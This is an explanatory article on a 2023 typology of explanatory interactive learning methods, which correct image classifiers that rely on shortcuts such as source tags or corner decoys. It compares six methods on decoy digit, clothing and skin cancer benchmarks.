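# Patrick Schramowski and colleagues' typology for mitigating shortcut behaviour in neural networks

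## What problem does the paper address, and where did it come from?

In *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2023, volume 5, pages 319 to 330), Felix Friedrich, Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting compare ways of correcting an image classifier that gives right answers for bad reasons. These methods are known as explanatory interactive learning, or XIL. In XIL, the model outputs a prediction together with an explanation, a person corrects either, and further training takes the correction into account. Friedrich and colleagues claim that these methods, though developed separately, all fit one four-step procedure, and that they allow a person to revise a neural network by giving feedback on its explanations.

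According to the paper's contributions statement, Friedrich, Stammer and Schramowski designed the experiments, and Friedrich ran them. Kersting directed the research and gave the initial input, and all four interpreted the data and drafted the text. The statement does not attribute any argument to a single author.

### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Training an image classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels people supplied. This process doesn't specify which part of the image the outputs should depend on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Such a rule relies on a confounder, a feature that is irrelevant to the task but happens to accompany the label in the training data.

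*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported a clear case of shortcut behaviour in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a bit of text near the bottom edge. A Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network, scored very well on the usual test, including on horses. The team then computed attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance for the output. On some horse pictures, the high scores were on the tag rather than the animal. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" output considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

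Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model gives right answers by relying on a confounder, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues in people's body language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that people seldom define the term formally, and treats it as matching its own definition of a shortcut.

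Ordinary testing misses the problem because the test images usually come from the same pool as the training images, so they contain the tags too. A model that looks for tags can then score as well as one that recognises horses. Geirhos and colleagues point out that distinguishing such models requires test data that differ systematically from the training set. They cite a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

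More labels do not help either. If the model already classifies a tagged horse photo as "horse", a person checking the answer has nothing to correct. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between output and label. Here there is almost none, so the photo barely changes the weights, whether the output rests on the mane or on the tag. Another thousand photos of tagged horses would also fit the rule that a tag means "horse". Correcting the model requires a different kind of feedback, which can show that the reason is wrong even though the answer is right.

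### Penalties first, then people

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built human feedback on a model's explanations into the training objective. Their explainer (a procedure that estimates which parts of an input a prediction depended on) was the input gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. An annotator marks irrelevant pixels in a feedback mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image. Training then penalises large gradients inside the marked region as well as wrong answers.

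They tried this on Decoy MNIST, handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the square depends on the digit, and in the test images it is random. Without the penalty, a network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same kind of network, trained and tested on digits without squares, gets 96%. Once the masks covered the squares in the training images, test accuracy rose to that level.

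A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more plainly that labels don't always determine which rule a network learns. Ross and colleagues made tiny colour images whose labels could always be predicted either from whether the four corner pixels matched or from whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Their networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising the networks for using the corners made them learn the other rule. This took roughly 1,000 annotated images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

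In both cases the researchers had planted the ambiguity themselves, so they knew where to put the masks without anyone looking at an explanation and reacting to it. They also tried a version without masks, in which each new network is penalised for relying on whatever the previous one relied on most, and an expert picks the best of the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, one such round was enough to recover the lost accuracy. Ross and colleagues suggested bringing people into the loop as a promising next step.

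Teso and Kersting (2019) took that step in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* and gave XIL its name. They started from active learning, in which an algorithm picks unlabelled examples, usually ones the model is uncertain about, and a person labels them. Shortcuts can easily go unnoticed in this process, because the person never sees what the model's predictions are based on and the algorithm tends to skip pictures that the model classifies confidently because of a confounder.

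Teso and Kersting therefore had the system present each chosen example with a prediction and an explanation, and let the person correct both. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, which is the new case, the person marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. Their method, CAIPI, then creates counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked parts altered and the correct label kept. Once there are enough copies with the confounder scrambled, it stops predicting the label. Unlike the gradient penalty, this method works with any type of model.

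On a clothing version of the decoy data, test accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample per training image. Five per image raised it to 86%, about the same as the gradient penalty's 85%. A program played the part of the person in these runs and gave complete and correct feedback. Teso and Kersting also repeated the colour experiment with two linear classifiers. Corrections steered the one suited to rules about a few pixels but had little effect on the other. The two researchers concluded that feedback works only if the model can capture the intended concept clearly.

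### The sugar beet experiment

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues moved on to a confounder that nobody had introduced on purpose. The nine authors included plant scientists as well as Teso and Kersting. Hänßler reported in *Trust in AI but not blindly* (2020) that Kersting regarded removing Clever Hans behaviour as one of the most important steps towards using AI in science and in safety-critical work.

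The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*, which causes a destructive leaf spot disease. The team cut out leaf discs two centimetres wide, placed them on a nutrient gel and imaged them daily over five days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light. The bands ranged from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, well past the visible range. The dataset contained 2,410 samples, 504 of them healthy. Only about half of the infected samples showed visible spots, yet a neural network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes).

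That looked too good, so the team computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM, an explainer that scores coarse regions of an image from the activity in a late layer of the network, and grouped the maps by similarity. For healthy samples, the maps highlighted leaf tissue. For infected ones, they highlighted the gel, even where spots were clearly visible. Measurements showed that the gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the network had found a real signal, but it would not help farmers because their beets do not grow on gel.

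A plant physiologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team then made a feedback mask for every image that marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They retrained the network from the same starting weights, using a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues but applying it to a late layer instead of the pixels. They describe the interaction as simulated, and all the masks did come from the physiologist's one general judgment.

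Afterwards the maps highlighted leaf tissue, and for infected samples often the spots themselves. These maps are weak evidence on their own, because the team chose the penalty strength by checking which value gave good maps. A better test needed images without the confounder. None existed, so the team made some by replacing everything outside the leaf in the test images with a uniform fill, computed from the training images in two ways.

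| Type of image | Background in the test images | Unrevised model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral | Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral | Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral | Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour | Original gel | 89% | 87%, with some reliance on the background left |

With two classes, 50% balanced accuracy is no better than guessing, so the second filling made the unrevised model useless. The revised model did better by 6 points with one filling and 32 with the other, which makes it hard to put a single number on the benefit. Its own accuracy also fell, from 95% to 87% or 82% depending on the filling. Some dependence on the background may have survived the correction, or the artificial images may have disturbed the network in some other way, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these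 explanations.

The team could not reliably correct the model that used ordinary colour images. They tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable maps in every run. Their explanation is that colour images lack the wavelengths outside the visible range that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly relied on. If so, stopping a model from using misleading features helps only when the data also contain relevant ones it can learn to use.

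### Do explanations affect trust?

Besides better models, XIL aimed for justified trust in them. Teso and Kersting had run a first survey with 17 students. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the system had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when they saw explanations that became correct, and 12% when the explanations stayed wrong.

Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study and ran it online with 106 participants. Each participant saw 30 black-and-white images of three by three pixels, with a model's answer and the correct one. An image counted as positive if both top corners were white. The model was a script whose accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% over three blocks of ten images. One group of 33 saw no explanations. A second group of 36 saw red dots on the two most relevant pixels, which settled on the two top corners from the sixth image onwards. The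 remaining 37 saw dots that settled on a wrong pair of pixels from the twelfth image onwards. All three groups saw the same predictions.

At the end, the participants filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation. Those who had seen wrong explanations reported significantly less trust than those who had seen correct ones (p = 0.0003) or none (p = 0.0016). As the AI's accuracy rose, participants in the other two groups agreed more strongly that it had learned the correct rule. Agreement did not rise significantly among those who had seen wrong explanations, even though every prediction in the last block was right.

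The authors reported no significant difference in overall trust between correct explanations and no explanations, so the study is better evidence that bad explanations reduce trust than that good ones increase it. It also tested only half of the XIL idea, because participants saw explanations but did not correct any. The results therefore don't show whether being able to correct a model makes people trust it more.

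### The gap by 2023

Other methods had appeared in the meantime. One rewards a network for relying on regions a person marks as right, and others apply penalties through different explainers. Friedrich and colleagues observed that each method had its own motivation and technical details, and that nobody had compared them in depth. Existing comparisons mostly used accuracy on data with a known confounder. The other popular check was to look at attribution maps before and after the correction.

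Accuracy is a poor guide when the test set still contains the confounder. The 2020 study also applied its penalty to horse pictures from PASCAL VOC. The maps shifted away from the source tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The model may have lost a shortcut that still worked on the test images, or the penalty may have damaged the model. Accuracy on a test set without the confounder would distinguish these explanations, but building one requires already knowing what the confounder is.

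People who look at maps can also miss shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand without noticing that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. Grouping the maps automatically revealed this.

The earlier experiments had also tested the methods under favourable conditions. Feedback was correct, it usually came with every training image, and training often began from scratch instead of from a model that had already learned a shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues set out to compare the methods under harder conditions, including masks that cover only half of the confounder and annotators who have time for only a few images.

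## How does the typology describe the methods?

Friedrich and colleagues describe every method as a version of one loop, which begins with two sets of examples. Those in the annotated set have both a label and feedback on an explanation. The rest lack at least one of the two, so a labelled photograph counts as unannotated until a person has checked the model's reasons for classifying it. After some initial training on the annotated set, four steps repeat:

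1. Select picks examples from the unannotated set.
2. Explain produces the model's prediction for each example and an explanation of it.
3. Obtain collects the person's corrections and converts them into a form that training can use.
4. Revise adds the corrected examples to the annotated set and trains the model again.

The loop stops when the budget of rounds runs out or the model is good enough.

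Most of this comes from CAIPI, the 2019 method of Teso and Kersting. Schramowski and colleagues had already extended its algorithm so that a correction becomes either counterexamples or a feedback mask. Friedrich and colleagues then treated each step as a module that different methods could fill, which let them include methods that weren't designed for an interactive loop. Teso, Stammer and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) that several of the techniques were originally offline, with no person responding during training. This left it unclear where the feedback would come from, since most datasets have no annotations showing which pixels are relevant.

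### The choices in each module

Select covers how examples are chosen (manually, at random or by a strategy) and how many the person sees. It limits every later step because people can't correct a shortcut that never appears in the chosen examples. According to *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), XIL systems usually choose the examples the model is least certain about. As the previous section explained, this tends to skip pictures that the model classifies confidently because of a confounder. The same study tested whether the order of the examples distorts people's feedback and concluded that XIL is largely robust to this if users know when the model has been updated.

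Explain does not specify an explainer, but the model limits the choice. Input gradients require a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly enough with its inputs for gradients to exist. Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network, the standard kind for images. LIME, described below, works on any classifier. A method that includes the explanation in its training objective is restricted further, because training must calculate how each weight affects the explanation. If the explanation is a gradient, this means taking the gradient of a gradient. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretations are Useful* that this more than doubles the memory needed, even for the simplest gradient methods.

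In the Obtain module, a person might respond to an attribution map by marking a region or making a general remark such as "never use the shape of this object". The module has to turn the response into a mask or a new training image. CAIPI, which uses new images, depends more on the explanation because people can correct only what the explanation presents as relevant, so they can't correct a confounder that the explainer misses. Anyone who knows where the confounder is can draw a mask for a penalty without looking at an explanation.

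The first decision in Revise is whether to penalise wrong reasons or reward right ones, which determines what the person has to mark in Obtain. Friedrich and colleagues expect people to find wrong reasons easier to identify, partly because the relevant part of an image is usually smaller than the irrelevant part. They add that rewarding right reasons does not guarantee that the model will avoid the confounder. The second decision is whether to change the training data or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Changing the data works with any model and any explainer.

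### The shared objective

Five of the six methods change the loss. Friedrich and colleagues take its general form from Rieger and colleagues:

**total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error**

The prediction error measures the mismatch between the model's outputs and the labels, as in ordinary training, and the explanation error measures the mismatch between the model's explanations and the person's feedback. Both depend on the same weights, so training adjusts them to keep the sum small. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the explanation error counts. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

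In the formulas below, E is the score that an explainer gives a pixel, and M is the value of the feedback mask at that pixel, either 0 or 1.

### Six methods in these terms

**RRR** (Right for the Right Reasons) is the input gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. For each marked pixel, it squares the gradient of the log probabilities summed over all classes. The explanation error is the sum of these squares, which equals the sum of (M × E)² over all pixels. Pixels with a mask value of 0 add nothing, so images without feedback can stay in the training set with an empty mask.

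Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients large in relevant regions instead, but decided against it. When an image is far from the boundary between two classes, a tiny change even to a relevant pixel should often make little difference, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because a person's mask may be imprecise.

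**RRR-G**, the version that Schramowski and colleagues used on the sugar beet images, applies the same squared penalty to Grad-CAM. According to *Grad-CAM* (2016), the method's maps come from the gradients flowing into a network's final convolutional layer. The 2020 study penalised the gradients at that layer, whereas the typology's formula multiplies the mask by the finished, normalised map. Because the map is coarse, it has to be enlarged to the size of the image, which leaves some doubt about which pixels it highlights.

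**RBR**, or Right for Better Reasons, uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one of its training examples were slightly different. The full calculation involves the inverse of the Hessian, a very large table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out. The remaining term measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the update to the weights. RBR multiplies this term by the input gradient and penalises the square of the product in the marked region. On simple two-dimensional data, the product showed the boundary between classes more sharply than input gradients alone.

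The original RBR mask also allows the value −1, for features the model should favour. But the published formula squares the product of mask and score, so −1 has the same effect as 1. Friedrich and colleagues avoid the problem by using only 0 and 1.

**CDEP**, or contextual decomposition explanation penalization, scores whole groups of pixels. Contextual decomposition goes through the network layer by layer and splits the output into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the part due to everything else. CDEP penalises the absolute difference between the group's score and a target set by the person. For coloured patches in skin cancer images, Rieger and colleagues set the target to zero. The method can also handle combinations of pixels. In one experiment, they set the importance of every individual pixel to zero, so that the network had to recognise digits by shape instead of colour.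 CDEP computes the scores in an ordinary forward pass, so it doesn't need a gradient of a gradient.

The typology's main text defines CDEP differently from the original, as the distance between the explanation and the mask. If 1 marks a wrong region, as it does for the other penalties, minimising this distance would push the confounder's score towards 1. This looks like a notation error, because the paper's supplement gives the original formula with separate targets. Friedrich and colleagues also treat CDEP as tied to contextual decomposition, whereas Rieger and colleagues write that any differentiable explainer could replace it. With input gradients and a target of zero, CDEP would be very close to RRR.

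**HINT**, or Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, is the only one of the six that uses a reward. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for answering questions about images and writing captions. Models for these tasks often ignore the picture and rely on language patterns, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The human feedback for the question task came from an earlier study, in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. This feedback covered about 6% of the dataset.

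The original HINT compares how the network and people rank image regions by importance. When they order a pair of regions differently, it penalises the gap between the network's two scores. Selvaraju and colleagues chose rankings because the human scores run from 0 to 1, while the network's have no fixed range. The typology uses a simpler version. Its explanation error is the sum of (E − M)² over each image, averaged over the images, where E is the normalised Grad-CAM map and M is 1 in the right regions.

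**CE** (counterexamples) is CAIPI's correction strategy. In the comparison, CAIPI uses LIME as its explainer. LIME creates many variations of an image with some parts removed and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, in which each weight estimates how much a part contributed to the output.

A counterexample can change the marked part in three ways: by randomising it, giving it an alternative value, or copying it from another training image of the same class. Friedrich and colleagues randomise it. Copying from the same class would help little if every image in the class had the same confounder in the same place.

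Teso and Kersting give a mathematical reason to expect counterexamples to work for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. If two copies of an example differ only in an irrelevant feature and both lie exactly on the classifier's margin, their weighted sums must be equal, so the irrelevant feature must have a weight of zero. Enough counterexamples therefore push that weight towards zero without any explicit rule. The argument does not apply directly to deep networks, where the evidence is experimental.

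The table lists the modules as Friedrich and colleagues set them up for their experiments, with the explanation errors added.

| Method | Select | Explain | Obtain | Revise | Explanation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Random | Input gradients | Mask | Penalty | Sum of (M × E)² |
| RRR-G | Random | Grad-CAM | Mask | Penalty | Sum of (M × E)² |
| RBR | Random | Influence functions | Mask | Penalty | Sum of (M × influence × input gradient)² |
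| CDEP | Random | Contextual decomposition | Mask | Penalty | Distance between a region's score and its target |
| HINT | Random | Grad-CAM | Mask | Reward | Sum of (E − M)² |
| CE | Random | LIME | Mask, turned into a new image | Larger dataset | None |

The methods' explanation errors differ greatly in scale, so each method needs a different λ. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two parts of the loss similar in size. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues used 1 for RRR-G, 10 for RRR, 1,000 for HINT, 100,000 for RBR and 1,000,000 for CDEP. They tried a range of values and kept those with the highest test accuracy. They could choose this way because the grey squares in the test images no longer matched the digits. They acknowledge that people working with real data may have no such test set.

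### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an image has two pixels, one in a digit and one in a decoy square. An explainer scores the digit pixel 0.2 and the decoy pixel 0.9. The model classifies the image correctly but relies mostly on the decoy.

For RRR, the person marks the decoy as wrong, so the mask is (0, 1). The explanation error is (0 × 0.2)² + (1 × 0.9)² = 0.81. With λ at 10, this adds 8.1 to the loss. If the model is confident in its correct answer, the prediction error is close to zero, so almost all of the loss comes from the decoy's score. The digit's score has no effect on the penalty. In a larger image, the model could also lower the penalty by switching to another irrelevant feature that nobody had marked.

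For HINT, the person marks the digit as right, so the mask is (1, 0). The explanation error is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The decoy contributes more than half of this error because the formula gives every unmarked pixel a target of zero. Friedrich and colleagues' version of HINT therefore penalises attention to confounders, although they describe HINT as not explicitly trained to avoid them.

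With the original ranking method, the error would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if the two pixels stood for two regions. It would drop to zero as soon as the digit's score passed the decoy's, for example at 0.95 against 0.9, and the model could still use the decoy almost as much as before. The warning that rewards may leave a confounder in place therefore fits the original method better than the version in the comparison.

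CE leaves the loss as it is and adds a copy of the image to the training data, with the decoy randomised and the label unchanged. A model that relies on the decoy will probably misclassify the copy. This raises the ordinary prediction error, so normal training can correct the model's reliance on the decoy.

### What the scheme leaves out

The experiments vary some modules much more than others. Together, the six methods use five explainers and three ways of revising the model, but selection is always random and feedback always starts as a mask. One experiment varies the number of masks and another varies their quality. Neither tests a better way of choosing examples, so the comparison cannot show how much one would help.

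Masks also restrict what a person can express. Teso and colleagues give the example of an attribution map that highlights a red sports car. The prediction might depend on the object being a car, being a sports car or being red, and the map looks the same in all three cases. A mask over the car has the same ambiguity. This doesn't matter in the benchmark images, because the grey squares are separate from the digits and everything inside them is irrelevant. It would matter if the confounder were a property of the object itself, such as its colour.

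Their survey covers a wider range of explanations and feedback. Some systems explain a prediction by showing the training examples that most influenced it, and let a person correct a wrong label. Others present rules that a person can edit, for instance by changing an age limit or removing a condition about gender. Concept-based models detect features that people can name and then predict from those, so a person can correct how the model uses a concept instead of a patch of pixels. The four modules can describe such systems, but the experiments don't include any of these systems.

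Friedrich and colleagues consider the loop too linear. Existing methods go through Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise once per round, whereas people explaining something to each other go back and forth. The researchers propose repeating Explain and Obtain before revising the model, as a step towards what they call "explanatory cooperative AI". In the sports car example, a person could ask for a second explanation that separates colour from shape before deciding what to correct. The paper does not build or test such a system.

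In their own experiments, they compute the masks from the known positions of the confounders or digits, so the process is less interactive than the diagram of the loop suggests. Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026), in *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, criticise this practice across XIL for images, where experts usually provide their annotations before training starts, regardless of how the model then behaves. This wastes information that emerges during training, so they instead formalise XIL as a series of interactions throughout that process.

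## What did the comparison of six methods find?

Friedrich and colleagues tested all six methods on three image datasets, each with a known confounder. On the two simpler datasets, most of the methods recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confounder. On the third, a collection of skin cancer images, none improved accuracy.

### Datasets and procedure

DecoyMNIST, the digits with grey corner squares from Ross and colleagues' 2017 experiment, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each square is 4 by 4 pixels, and its shade indicates the digit only in the training images. DecoyFMNIST adds the same squares to FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes that are harder to tell apart than digits.

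ISIC19 contains about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, all on lighter skin, each with a diagnosis of benign or malignant. It has a naturally occurring confounder. According to Rieger and colleagues, about half of the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". Friedrich and colleagues left the patched images out of their main test set, but they warn that the data may contain other confounders.

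Schramowski and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers for the grey squares. For the skin images, they used VGG16, a larger network already trained on everyday photographs. Each result is an average of five runs. In the standard tests, every training image came with a correct, computer-generated mask, and they applied the correction from the start of training.

### The wrong reason score

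Accuracy on a clean test set shows whether a model still gives right answers without the confounder, but not whether its explanations have improved. Friedrich and colleagues therefore introduced the wrong reason score, or WR:

**WR = confounder pixels marked as important ÷ all confounder pixels**

To calculate WR, they take an attribution map, set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. Every pixel above a threshold counts as important. The threshold can be the average pixel value across all the maps for the test set. If 4 of a grey square's 16 pixels exceed the threshold, WR is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, or 25%.

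A pixel that barely exceeds the threshold counts as much as the most important pixel in the image. As Friedrich and colleagues point out, a score of zero also doesn't prove that the model uses the right reasons. The model could be using another irrelevant feature outside the mask.

### Accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on a second ISIC19 test set, which has the same malignant images but benign images with patches.

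| Model | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19, no patches | ISIC19, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – |
| Unrevised | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 92.6 |

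On DecoyMNIST, every method came within about two points of the model trained without squares. The unrevised model already scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) attributes this partly to the task, in which the rule linking shades to digits is not simple and the digits are not very hard to recognise. Unrevised networks also score differently across studies on this kind of data, with 55% for Ross and colleagues' network and 60.1% for Rieger and colleagues', so the gain depends on the network as well as the method.

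The methods differed more clearly on DecoyFMNIST. RRR matched the model trained without squares, and CE and RBR came close. RRR-G and CDEP recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, and HINT recovered none. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding right reasons, as HINT does, was not enough to overcome the confounder.

Small squares in the corners are an easy case because they never overlap with the object. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, tried a harder version in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. Their unrevised network scored 15.1%. The RRR penalty raised this to 72.5%, while CDEP stayed at 14.5%. Combining the RRR penalty with training on images whose irrelevant half had been altered gave 96.9%, so the digits were still learnable. The success of all six methods on DecoyMNIST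 is therefore little evidence that they can handle larger confounders.

### The skin cancer images

On ISIC19 images without patches, RRR-G equalled the unrevised model's 88.4%. RBR did much worse, and the other methods scored lower by no more than a point.

Overall accuracy is a crude measure for these data because most of the images are benign. Rieger and colleagues count 19,372 benign images and 2,282 malignant ones. If half of the benign images have patches and are left out, a model that always predicts "benign" would still score about 81%, slightly above RBR's 80.3%.

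The second test set contains the same malignant images as the first, so a difference in accuracy between them comes mainly from the benign images. The unrevised model did 4.6 points better when the benign images had patches. If the methods had stopped the models from using patches, this gap should have shrunk. It shrank by less than a point with RRR-G and CDEP and grew with the other four, reaching 14.2 points with RBR. Friedrich and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models still use the patches to some extent. Heo and colleagues suggest that patched images may be easier to classify because they show the lesion at a smaller scale. If so, there may have been less of a shortcut to correct.

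Studies using other measures did find changes. Rieger and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cancers and raises few false alarms. On images without patches, CDEP raised the score from 0.56 to 0.61, whereas RRR lowered it to 0.46. Rieger's team had too little computer memory to try many settings for RRR, so the comparison may understate how well it can work.

Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for each kind of image:

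| Model | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| RRR penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |

Both methods made the network better at recognising benign lesions without a patch, as a correction should. But the share of cancers it missed rose from about 20% to 37% or 38%. With the RRR penalty, this is barely visible in the average accuracy over the two classes, which fell only from 77.3% to 76.4%. Similar shifts could have occurred in the 2023 paper, where accuracy changed little, and in a medical setting they would matter more than the average.

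### Wrong reason scores

Friedrich and colleagues calculated WR with three explainers: input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. These are the scores for DecoyMNIST in per cent, where lower is better:

| Explainer | Unrevised | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 27.8 | 46.8 | 14.7 |
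| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 53.8 | 36.9 |

HINT's input gradient score of 11.9 is uncertain. A follow-up by Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, repeats the table but gives the score as 21.9. If the later figure is right, HINT barely changed that score.

Unsurprisingly, RRR and RRR-G each had the lowest score on the explainer whose maps they penalise during training. Their scores on the other explainers also fell, but by a smaller proportion, and LIME still marked about a third of the square as important.

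Five of the 54 WR scores (six methods, three explainers and three datasets) rose compared with the unrevised model, although Friedrich and colleagues summarise their 2023 results as a fall in WR for all methods on all datasets. On DecoyMNIST, HINT raised the Grad-CAM score from 38.7% to 46.8%, even though the model's accuracy recovered to 96.6%. On DecoyFMNIST, HINT raised the input gradient score from 25.0% to 29.4%, and CDEP raised the Grad-CAM score from 34.8% to 39.1%. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that these two methods hardly reduce WR.

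On ISIC19 most scores fell, but accuracy did not rise. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that XIL can improve explanations without improving accuracy. The scores do show that the maps changed, but the accuracies are not evidence that the models' behaviour also improved.

### Wrong and incomplete feedback

The next test replaced the correct masks with worse ones. Arbitrary masks marked a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the object, so they should have made no difference. Incomplete masks covered only half of the square or, for HINT, half of the object. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the unrevised model.

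| Method | DecoyMNIST: arbitrary | Half | Correct | DecoyFMNIST: arbitrary | Half | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
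| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones on DecoyMNIST, and two-thirds as much on DecoyFMNIST. Its recovery therefore can't be credited to the content of the feedback, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it fails this sanity check. Heo and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which a badly scaled penalty makes a network less sensitive to its whole input, including the confounder. Friedrich and colleagues also report that CDEP gained 3.5 and 6.0 points with completely empty masks, but these gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

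RBR lost an average of 22.1 points on DecoyMNIST, with a standard deviation of 39.6. If every run had dropped to chance accuracy, the average loss would have been about 69 points, so probably only some runs collapsed. A user with one badly placed set of masks could get a model that collapses or one that doesn't.

Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete feedback as nearly on par with correct feedback for all methods. On DecoyMNIST this is true of RRR, RBR, CDEP and HINT, but RRR-G gained only half as much as it did with correct feedback, and CE only a third. On DecoyFMNIST, among the methods that had worked at all, only CDEP came close to its result with correct masks. Friedrich and colleagues explain that CE does poorly because its new images still contain half of the square, which is enough to give away the label.

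HINT's result on DecoyFMNIST is stranger, because masks covering half of each garment raised accuracy by 21 points while complete masks didn't raise it at all. This undermines the suggestion that rewards are too weak for this dataset, and the paper doesn't explain it. The settings may have contributed, since HINT's λ, the weight of the explanation error, was only 0.1 on DecoyFMNIST, compared with 1,000 on DecoyMNIST. However, the supplement lists the same λ for all experiments on a dataset, so this alone wouldn't explain why half masks worked better than complete ones.

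### How many corrections are enough?

In the standard tests, all 60,000 training images had masks. Friedrich and colleagues then provided masks for random subsets of different sizes. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for every method. RRR needed a few dozen to overcome the confounder, whereas CE needed considerably more. One likely reason is that each CE correction adds one image to a training set in which tens of thousands of others still support the shortcut, while a penalty can give a few corrections much more weight.

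The hessian.AI press release *Better interaction with artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Friedrich saying that "often a handful of interactions are enough", but the experiment supports a few dozen for the best method on these data. With only five random masks, there is a good chance that at least one of the four corners would have no mask.

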